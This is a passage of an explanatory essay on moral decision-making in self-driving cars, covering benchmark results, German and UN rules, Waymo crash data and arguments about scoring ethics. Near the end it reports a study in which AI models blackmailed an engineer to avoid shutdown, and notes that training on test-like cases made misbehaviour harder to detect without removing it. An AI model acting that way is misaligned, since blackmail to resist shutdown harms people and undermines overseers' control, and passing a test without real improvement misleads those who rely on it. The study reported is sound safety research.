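CPW-Drive also puts human values into a driving model's prompt, but its makers score it mainly by whether the car crashes. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract keywords from 131 Confucian classics, then reduced the keywords to ten principles, including benevolence, propriety, moderation and courage. At each step, the driving model receives the three most similar traffic situations from a library of 135 worked cases, not the classics themselves. Each case includes the relevant principles, a line of reasoning and an action. A researcher with a doctorate in Chinese philosophy reviewed the cases.

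A run in the highway simulator counted as a success if the car completed 30 decisions without a collision. The researchers ran each version 200 times at each of three levels of traffic. The percentages of successful runs were:

| Guidance | Lightest traffic | Medium | Densest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with Confucian principles | 93.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| Cases without principles | 85.5 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
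| Cases with general safety rules | 88.0 | 72.0 | 44.0 |
| Cases without principles, plus an instruction to drive conservatively | 93.0 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| No cases | 84.0 | 70.0 | 57.0 |

These comparisons are better controlled than CARE-Drive's because they test one kind of guidance against other kinds as well as against no guidance. The principles appear to add 5 to 9 percentage points, though the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. The car also drove more slowly relative to surrounding traffic than the rival systems did.

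It is less certain that Confucian values produced the gain. Removing the principles also meant generating new reasoning and actions for the cases, so the quality of the cases may have changed too. In the densest traffic, the version with safety rules crashed more often than the one with no cases, which suggests its cases were poor examples. Almost every moral tradition also shares the goal of avoiding collisions.

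Bi and colleagues also used an existing automated evaluator to score 40 of the system's decisions for conformity with Confucian values, and the average was 4.40 out of 5. But they gave the evaluator the model's reasoning as well as its action, and they had prompted the model to reason from the principles. In one printed example, the car keeps its lane and speed because there is plenty of room ahead and a vehicle close by on the left. The explanation cites wisdom, propriety, moderation, empathy, righteousness and benevolence. The researchers did not report a conformity score for the version without principles, which might have made the same choice and explained it in plainer words.

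## What laws, standards and companies require of a car's moral decisions

A manufacturer does not need any of the scores described so far to put a driverless car on the road. The laws and standards below set at most a few moral limits, and their other requirements concern the car's safety or the company's procedures. Germany is the clearest example of a country with such limits in law. In 2026 the Bundestag's research service still described it as an international pioneer in legislating on automated driving.

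### Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's federal transport minister, drew up twenty rules. A former constitutional judge led its fourteen members, who included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The government adopted a plan to implement the rules two months later, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

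The commission wanted cars to drive so defensively that dilemmas do not arise. Three of its rules cover the accidents that happen anyway:

- Rule 7 puts human life first. A car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 holds that a real dilemma, such as one life against another, depends on the particular situation, so nobody can program an ethically unquestionable answer.
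- Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

Rules 7 and 8 are in tension. The commission knew that rule 7, which puts people before property, could lead to serious harm, for example if the car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers can implement it and it should reduce harm in most cases. The same argument would support other rules of thumb, including some that rule 8 seems to discourage.

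### Whether numbers count

The commission's difficulty with comparing numbers of lives goes back to a 2006 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court on a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2020) raises the related worry that letting algorithms decide who lives and who dies could look like approval of the idea that lives differ in worth.

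The Ethics Commission argued that programming a car is different because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it harms a few people. On this argument, a car may be programmed to minimise the number of victims if the programming reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

That condition is demanding. The Munich team's ethical planner fails it if the selfish planner is the baseline, because the car and other vehicles fared worse. Compared with the planner that ignored risk, the ethical planner reduced harm by 23% for the car, 51% for other vehicles and 81% for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Whether it passes against that baseline depends on how literally one takes "equal".

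The commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. If a car's brakes fail with two people in front of it, it may not swerve into a third person on the pavement, who was in no danger until the car turned. But suppose six people are on the crossing ahead, and the car will hit two of them if it steers left and four if it steers right. Because all six are already in danger, the commission thought it might be reasonable to demand the option that kills the fewest people. Its members could not agree, and they asked for further study.

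### What the 2021 law requires

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The government's draft, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If the car cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, the system must consider how important each is, with human life as the highest priority.
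- If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not weight them further by personal features.

A Bundestag committee recommended passing the bill with amendments. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, gives the same three conditions for the Act as passed.

The law's ban on considering personal features is narrower than the commission's. It applies only when lives are in danger, so as worded, a car that had to break either an old person's leg or a young person's could still consider age, which the commission's Rule 9 would forbid. The law also leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting victims. On its own, the law's duty to reduce harm might even favour swerving into the one person on the pavement, although a German court would presumably interpret that duty in light of the 2006 ruling.

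| What a scoring tool might do | Commission's rules (2017) | Three conditions in the law (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank people by age, gender or health | Prohibited | Prohibited when lives are in danger |
| Put people before property | Required | Required for human life |
| Prefer fewer victims | Perhaps acceptable as a general aim, but not by sacrificing someone who was in no danger | Not mentioned |
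| Protect passengers first | No duty of self-sacrifice, but people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Not mentioned |
| Give less weight to someone who breaks traffic rules | Not settled | Not mentioned |

Ethical Valence Theory's example ranking, which sorts people partly by age, would break both sets of rules. The "fair innings" attribute in Augmented Utilitarianism would also break them whenever lives were at stake. The Munich planner avoids this problem by leaving out age and gender, but the three conditions leave open whether its discount for rule-breakers is lawful. An injury formula that took account of a pedestrian's frailty, even to protect frail people better, would be doubtful under rule 9 because frailty is part of a person's physical constitution.

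The Bundestag draft also differs from Gerdes and Thornton, who would let the car weigh crossing a solid line against a delay. Under the draft, a car that can continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping. The car then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who, at least on paper, decides whether to allow it.

The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants a permit when the car meets the technical requirements and the manufacturer has formally declared that it does. The draft doesn't require an ethical score, a set of test dilemmas or the weights in the car's cost function, but it does require the car's keeper to store data on accidents and near misses, including speed, position and software version. The thirteen kinds of data don't include the paths that the planner rejected or the values that the cost function gave them, so an investigator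 could see what the car did but would struggle to check whether it had weighted anyone by age. An ordinance by the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (2022) supplements the law, which parliament last amended in May 2026.

### European, British and United Nations rules

The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) contains an independent expert group's recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. The group proposed using principles for distributing risk to handle dilemmas, an approach close to the Munich planner's.

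ISO 39003, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, gives guidance on the ethical questions designers should consider when making autonomous vehicles safe. It doesn't prescribe what the car should decide, so two companies could follow it and build cars that behave differently in the same crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher bar than the average driver. An earlier UK government policy paper made detailed recommendations for the new framework.

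The most specific rule is United Nations Regulation 157, which covers systems that drive by themselves in a lane while a person stays ready to take over. As Hölzer explains, such a car may swerve to avoid a crash only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for its passengers and other road users, the car would not hit anyone else in its predicted path, and it would not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

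These conditions settle part of the question the German commission left open. A car that follows them may not swerve into one person to save five, because the second condition rules out the collision however many people it would save. Engineers could also test the conditions in a simulator, which they could hardly do with a duty to respect human dignity.

| | Status in late 2026 | What it examines |
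|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act | In force | Safety and the maker's declaration, within a few moral limits |
| European Commission expert report | Advice, not binding | Ethics, but without a test |
| ISO 39003 | Voluntary guidance | The design process |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with full operation planned for the second half of 2027 | Safety |
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding in the EU | Safety, including when a car may swerve |

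The United States took a softer approach in 2016, when its road safety regulator asked developers to certify that they had considered ethics. Replacement guidance dropped the request in 2017. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) discusses the 2016 request.

### What the companies say

Developers seldom discuss dilemmas in their own documents. *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Martins Martinho Bessa, 2022), a Delft dissertation, compared industry reports with the academic literature. Trolley problems dominated the academic debate. The companies accepted that their cars would not eliminate accidents, but only alluded to cases where harm is unavoidable. They seemed to prefer designs that carried the least liability, relying on traffic rules, crash-avoidance software and quick investigations.

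That preference probably explains much of the silence. If a company wrote down a rule for choosing between victims, lawyers for the victims' families would ask to see it. A car that obeyed the law and braked as hard as it could would be much easier to defend.

People in the industry tend to deny that self-driving cars face the trolley problem. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016) reports that an engineer at Google's sister company X said that year that its cars had never had to pick between "the baby stroller or the grandmother" in millions of miles. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports, and questions, the view of David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, that the trolley problem is a myth because in theory a self-driving car could never face an accident it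 couldn't prevent.

The doubt is justified, because Waymo's own figures imply that its driverless cars had been in about 180 crashes with injuries by the end of June 2026. Many of these were probably other drivers' fault, but the cars did not prevent them. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has been more realistic. When an interviewer asked in 2025 whether society would accept a death caused by a robot car, she said she thought it would. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticised her for accepting such deaths instead of working towards streets where nobody dies.

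Twohig's headline claim, that cars will never choose who lives and dies, is more plausible if it means that no car will compare two people and pick one. No company is known to have built a car that does this. But a motion planner has to return a path even when every path might hit someone, and the path it returns affects who gets hurt. It is unknown how often this happens on real roads, because Waymo's published crash data don't show whether the car could have avoided the crash. The German commission wanted an independent public agency to study such accidents, which might show how often they happen.

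Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes a position that companies could state openly. A car owes a legal duty of care to everyone on the road, including a driver who has just run a red light. It should do all it can to avoid that driver "without dragging anybody else into it". This resembles the commission's protection of uninvolved people, and it means the car doesn't have to compare how many people each path would injure. The position is less useful after a mechanical failure, when the car may be heading for several blameless people.

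### Should the public decide?

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who had earlier criticised the Munich planner's principles, think leaving such cases to companies is a mistake. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), they write that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". Under their method, which Hölzer reviews at length, a policy gains support if the public favours it and if it fits established moral theories. They use human rights to decide when the result is unclear.

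Age is their example of a tie. Moral Machine visitors favoured the young, but 61.1% of people in Bigman and Gray's study chose to treat all ages equally when they had that option. Kantians would ignore age, while utilitarians would favour the young because they have more years to live. The human right to equality breaks the tie by ruling out the use of age, as German law also does.

Paulo and Kirchmair are more confident about the role of numbers. They call the preference for saving the larger group perhaps the book's most important finding, and report that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants kept it even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and 17.9% choosing to save more lives. If Hölzer is right, the book loses its best evidence on the question that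 divided the German commission. This would not show that the public is indifferent to how many people are saved, since participants may have chosen equal treatment because they dislike having a car decide at all.

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral candidate, also objects that the debate overestimates what the cars can do. Current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. Swerving creates new dangers, because other road users may react unpredictably and a car that leaves the road may roll over. Hölzer concludes that a car facing a crash should brake by default, not swerve.

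Braking in a straight line is good advice for today's cars, and it fits Regulation 157. But Hölzer also presents it as consistent with Paulo and Kirchmair's rules, one of which is to save the greatest number. That is true only while the result of swerving is too uncertain to compare. If a car could clearly see five people ahead and one to the side, braking in a straight line would protect the one and leave the five at risk. Many people would approve of that, and the German commission probably would too, but it is still a decision about who bears the risk. Better sensors would make such cases easier to recognise, so the public would still face the question of who should bear it.

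### Crash rates as the working yardstick

In practice, people judge driverless fleets by how often they crash compared with human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they were in about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that average human drivers would have had in the same areas.

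An independent study supports the direction of this result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, though the researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes those were. San Francisco has one of the largest reductions in Waymo's injury figures (90%), but only 35% in the IIHS figures, behind Phoenix and Los Angeles. This is partly because Waymo's figures count injuries, while the IIHS figures count reportable crashes of any kind.

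The IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. It also considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

Comparing the cars with average human drivers sets a low bar, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to using it as the standard. Waymo says a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be useful, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that insisting on perfection delays cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. The average driver is the right comparison for deciding whether to allow the cars, and the German commission's rule 2 likewise requires, at a minimum, that they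 cause less harm than human drivers do. But beating that average does not show that a company has done enough, and Waymo itself says that these figures do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough".

Even Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to conclude much from about deaths. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives the American rate for 2024 as 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, or only about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. The cars have also driven under limited conditions, on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

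### Who bears the remaining risk

Hölzer warns that a lower total can hide a shift in risk, for instance from passengers to pedestrians. Waymo's figures show no such shift. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, those that injured cyclists by 86% and those that injured motorcyclists by 82%.

Waymo's safety gains have been smaller for people in other vehicles than for its own passengers. The company reports one rate for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off and another for crashes in which an airbag went off in its own car. Subtracting the second from the first gives the rate of crashes in which an airbag went off only in another vehicle.

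| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag went off in the car being counted | 1.06 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Airbag went off only in another vehicle | 0.55 | 0.24 | about 56% |

Everyone is better off, but most of the remaining airbag crashes now set off airbags only outside the Waymo. One reason is that rear-end crashes still happen, and they account for nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, reports in its abstract that driverless cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. Many of the people counted in the table's second row were therefore probably in a car whose driver hit a Waymo. One could argue that those drivers, though not their passengers, are responsible for their own risk.

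Some differences in risk between groups don't appear in the figures. Hölzer notes that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and that recognition software may do worse on groups that were rare in its training data. The German ban on weighting people by personal features wouldn't obviously cover this, because failing to detect a child is different from giving the child less weight. The reduction for children could be much smaller than Waymo's 93% reduction for all pedestrians, which is based on only seven crashes, too few to divide by age.

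## Arguments over whether ethics can be benchmarked

Crash rates count something that almost everyone agrees is bad. An ethical score is meant to measure more than that, but there are several general arguments that no automated score can. These arguments apply to all the tools described so far, though they differ in what they rule out.

### A benchmark without an answer key

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. By a benchmark they mean a dataset together with a metric for comparing systems on a task. Their main argument runs as follows:

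1. A benchmark needs a ground truth to compare a system's answers with.
2. For ethics, the ground truth would have to be a set of moral facts.
3. Philosophers dispute whether there are any. Error theorists, for example, hold that all moral claims are false, and emotivists hold that they express feelings and are neither true nor false.
4. So researchers who claim to benchmark ethics take for granted something they haven't shown.

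The second step needs defending, because software can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses even though unicorns don't exist. In the version of their paper published in 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the pictures are real and people agree on what counts as a unicorn. Data on social conventions would be real too, but a test based on that data would measure conventions, which differ between groups. This is a good reply, but it implies that such a test does measure something, even if the result can't be called a measure of how ethical a system is.

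The premises also don't support the word "impossible". If it is an open question whether moral facts exist, it is also an open question whether a benchmark could track them. LaCroix and Luccioni therefore add that even if the facts exist, a machine will meet endlessly many rare situations that no test set includes. That argument seems to prove too much, because it applies equally to pedestrian detectors, where lives are also at stake, and nobody concludes that testing them is impossible.

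Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, can reject the argument at the third step. But a test designer can't get the correct answers from realism alone, because two realists can disagree about the moral facts in the tunnel problem.

A better reply starts from cases where people with different moral theories agree. Hardly anyone thinks it is acceptable for a car to run over a pedestrian to save ten seconds, so a test designer can mark that answer wrong without settling whether moral facts exist.

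*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Three people from a pool of five judged each of 500 short cases, and they agreed on the verdict about 88% of the time. For everyday wrongs, they also chose the principles behind their verdict, such as harm or promise-keeping. The overlap between two people's choices averaged only 0.42, where 1 means identical lists.

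Five annotators can't establish near-universal agreement, and Machidon and colleagues treat the majority verdict as a practical reference point, not as moral truth. They were mainly interested in language models. Three leading models matched the majority verdict in 88 to 89% of cases but often gave different reasons, so the researchers warn against equating agreement with alignment. But on the everyday wrongs, the overlap between models and people was 0.35, not far below the overlap between two people.

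A test limited to easy cases is mostly useful for identifying planners with serious faults. A planner that passes may still behave unacceptably in the cases where people disagree, which are the cases a company would most like to have scored.

LaCroix and Luccioni propose speaking of values instead of ethics, because values always belong to somebody. Researchers could then make claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". For the Munich planner, such a claim might be that in simulated traffic it keeps everyone's risk below one in 100,000 whenever a path allows this, and that its designers chose this limit. Anyone can check that claim, and readers who disagree with the limit can direct their objections to the designers.

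The proposal doesn't help anyone choose V, and a company could pick values that its car already satisfies. But it shows that cars can still be scored against a stated standard, although the ground-truth argument rules out the unqualified claim that one car is more ethical than another.

### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MoReBench* (2025) is an attempt to score moral reasoning without relying on correct verdicts. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, such as identifying a particular consideration or explaining how two considerations interact. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a language model checks whether an answer meets it.

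Experts tested whether the criteria favoured one conclusion by writing carefully argued essays for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could be due to chance. This approach is a good practical answer to the ground-truth argument because it allows for reasonable disagreement about what to do.

A list of what good reasoning must mention is itself a moral judgment. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) found that 44% of MoReBench's human-written rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule about how general they should be. Rewriting them to fit the rule raised the models' scores for the same answers by 18.4 points on average.

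Other tests measure properties that can be scored without agreed right answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring the structure of a model's moral judgments before anyone decides which values it should have. Incoherence is a fault under almost any moral theory, but coherence is easy to achieve. Even a planner that always protects its passengers, however much harm this does to everyone else, is coherent.

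*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests the two properties separately. For consistency, it checks whether a model's verdict stays the same when the order of the options is swapped. Its validity tests include whether a model automatically sides with the person telling the story and whether it can identify the moral of a fable. Models trained to reward their own moral arguments were "decisive but pliable". Even the fable test needs an answer key, which comes from literary convention.

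Benchmarks outside ethics can also have doubtful validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in nearly every paper. But people can usually fix a faulty arithmetic test because they agree on the right answers, whereas they may disagree about whether a moral test is faulty at all.

### From approval to acceptability

A second argument against survey-based scores is that most people can approve of something wrong, so a survey showing that most people approve of a decision doesn't show that the decision is acceptable.

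LaCroix and Luccioni use this argument against treating the Moral Machine as a benchmark. The survey records what respondents think a car should do, but it doesn't follow that the car should do it. LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge that Awad and colleagues presented the survey as purely descriptive, but add that several of the same researchers used its data to propose a voting-based system for ethical decisions.

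Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two tasks that moral tests often confuse. One is to predict the judgments j that a population π would give on a question q:

P(j | q, π)

The other task is to derive a judgment by valid steps from the principles of a stated theory. A system can do one task well and the other badly. The second task has correct answers that don't depend on opinion. Maximin, for instance, favours the same option whatever the public thinks of it. Kierans and colleagues want experts from several moral traditions to build datasets of this kind. A high score on one would show that a system applies a theory correctly, but not that anyone should adopt the theory.

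Defenders of public input can accept that majorities make mistakes. Their best reply is that democratic approval makes a rule legitimate, though not necessarily morally correct. People who share a road need a common rule and will go on disagreeing about which is best. If they choose one by a fair procedure, even those who lose have a reason to accept the result. For example, if a town council sets a speed limit of 30 km/h, a resident who thinks it should be 20 still has to respect it.

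A survey is a poor substitute for democratic lawmaking. Voters can remove legislators, opponents can argue against a bill before it passes, and courts can strike down a law that violates people's rights. The students who supplied the weights for Augmented Utilitarianism had no mandate from the pedestrians those weights might affect. Paulo and Kirchmair's method is better in one respect, because it also checks a popular policy against moral theories and human rights, but a parliament would still have to adopt the result.

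Once a legitimate body has adopted a rule, a tool can score compliance with it. Simulated crashes like those of Tang and colleagues could check a car against the German ban on weighting people by personal features. The argument from approval rules out treating popularity as permission, but it doesn't rule out this kind of score, or using surveys to inform a legislature and predict public anger.

### Adding up moral theories

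An overall score has to put different values on one scale. If some values have no common unit, the total depends on a choice of units that moral principles don't determine. In what Chang calls hard cases, for example, no option is better overall, so any ranking a formula produces is invented.

One reply is that people and machines trade such values against each other all the time. Every motion planner with weights in its cost function does this, but having to make trade-offs doesn't prove that there is a correct way to make them.

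Philosophers of moral uncertainty offer a more ambitious reply. Instead of asking how much each value matters, a designer could ask how likely each moral theory is to be right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, wrote the standard book on this approach. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes maximising expected choiceworthiness as the most influential proposal. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an action. The rule multiplies it by the credence in that theory, meaning the degree of belief that it is correct, and adds up the results:

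EC(a) = Σ Cᵢ × CWᵢ(a)

The car in the earlier example can expose a pedestrian to a 10% risk and its passenger to none (option A), or each of them to a 6% risk (option B). Suppose its designer has 60% credence in a theory that minimises total risk and 40% in one that minimises the highest individual risk. Under each theory, an option's score is the negative of the risk that theory minimises, in percentage points.

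| | Total-risk theory (60%) | Highest-risk theory (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | −10 | −10 | −10.0 |
| Option B | −12 | −6 | **−9.6** |
| Option A, second theory's scores halved | −10 | −5 | **−8.0** |
| Option B, second theory's scores halved | −12 | −3 | −8.4 |

With the original numbers, the car takes B. Halving the second theory's scores makes it take A, although neither that theory's ranking of the options nor the designer's credences have changed. Both theories' scores are in percentage points, but that doesn't make a point of total risk exactly as bad as a point of highest risk. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) makes the same objection by imagining one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", and doubts that utilitarianism and deontology have any common scale.

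A theory with extreme scores can also determine the result. If the designer gives only 1% credence to a theory that scores any risk to a passenger at −1,000, option B loses about 10 points, far more than its 0.4-point lead. This is the "fanaticism" in the 2023 paper's title.

Language models don't supply the missing scale either. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) points out that the probability a model gives to a label does not measure choiceworthiness. A model may give a 99% probability to the label "wrong" for a white lie, even if the lie is only slightly wrong.

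### Giving each theory an equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose rescaling the theories so that their scores have the same variance, a measure of spread. They argue that this is the most plausible way to give each theory equal influence.

In the example, each theory would then give its preferred option +1 and the other −1. Option A gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and option B gets −0.2, so the car chooses A. Halving a theory's scores beforehand no longer changes the result.

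The remedy has two drawbacks. When there are only two options, the theory with more credence always wins, no matter how much is at stake under the other. Adding a third option can also change which of the first two is chosen, even if nobody would choose the third. Suppose the planner generates a path D that exposes both people to a 10% risk. Nobody would choose D, because B is safer for both of them. But D spreads out the first theory's scores much more than the second's, and after rescaling, B beats A by 0.84 to 0.27. Designers could avoid this by calculating the variance over a fixed list of situations, but they would have to decide what goes on the list.

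In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson raises a deeper problem for methods that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation. Over a series of decisions, they can recommend choices that are worse than the opposite choices according to every theory. For example, three theories might have equal credence, and in each of three decisions, one option might be slightly good (a gain of 1) according to two theories and terrible (a loss of 10) according to the third, which is a different theory each time. A rule that rescales each decision separately will choose that option every time, for a net loss of 8 according to each theory.

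A moral parliament could avoid that result through bargaining. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine an assembly where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our confidence in it. In the car example, the 40 delegates who care about the highest risk might give way on small differences in return for a strict cap on anyone's risk. The delegates can bargain without a common unit for comparing theories, but the outcome depends on the rules of debate.

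Newberry and Ord favour a voting rule for their moral parliament in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Two identical cars could therefore act differently in the same situation, which would be hard to explain to the family of someone who was injured. The parliament seems better suited to a committee negotiating a car's limits in advance than to the car itself.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that ranks moral theories by priority and uses a lower-ranked theory only when the higher ones leave the choice open. In its example, a utilitarian theory favours stealing insulin and an absolute prohibition favours waiting. Ranking one theory above the other settles the conflict without measuring both on a common scale, but somebody has to choose the order, and theories with equal priority need another method.

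The sceptics are right that none of these remedies produces a neutral overall number, but they have no good argument against reporting total risk and highest risk separately. Theories also don't need a common scale when they agree. The two in the example would agree if the car could brake early and lower both people's risks.

### When the score becomes the target

The last argument applies even to a well-chosen score. A test samples only some of the behaviour it is meant to measure. Developers who train a system to do well on the test can improve the sampled behaviour without changing the rest. A high score after such training is therefore weak evidence of how the system behaves outside the test.

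In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested AI models on fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much of that data it fell to 1%.

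Training on cases like those in the test almost eliminated the problem on the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

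The best reply comes from the same experiments, which also used a dataset of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This dataset was 28 times smaller and much less similar to the test, yet training on it produced the same improvement and better results on a broader assessment. A better score can therefore reflect better behaviour if the training doesn't imitate the test and a separate assessment confirms the gain. However, the researchers compared many datasets by their test results, so the test still influenced their choices. They also acknowledge that all their assessments cover a limited set of failures.

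A carmaker would have a strong incentive to tune its planner to a published list of dilemmas, and LaCroix and Luccioni worry that it would then advertise its car as more ethical than its competitors' cars. Keeping questions private makes this tuning harder, so *MoReBench* withholds half of its scenarios. A score on published dilemmas can still help engineers find faults, provided they don't train on the test, but it does little to support an advertising claim without results from tests that the company has never seen.

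Hiding the test questions doesn't fix a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing. One version of MoReBench's score penalises long answers to stop models from gaining points by mentioning everything. A model whose answers average 2,000 characters gets half the score it would get at 1,000. Kierans and colleagues object that this rule favours minimal answers that meet the criteria without showing the reasoning, which the benchmark was supposed to examine.
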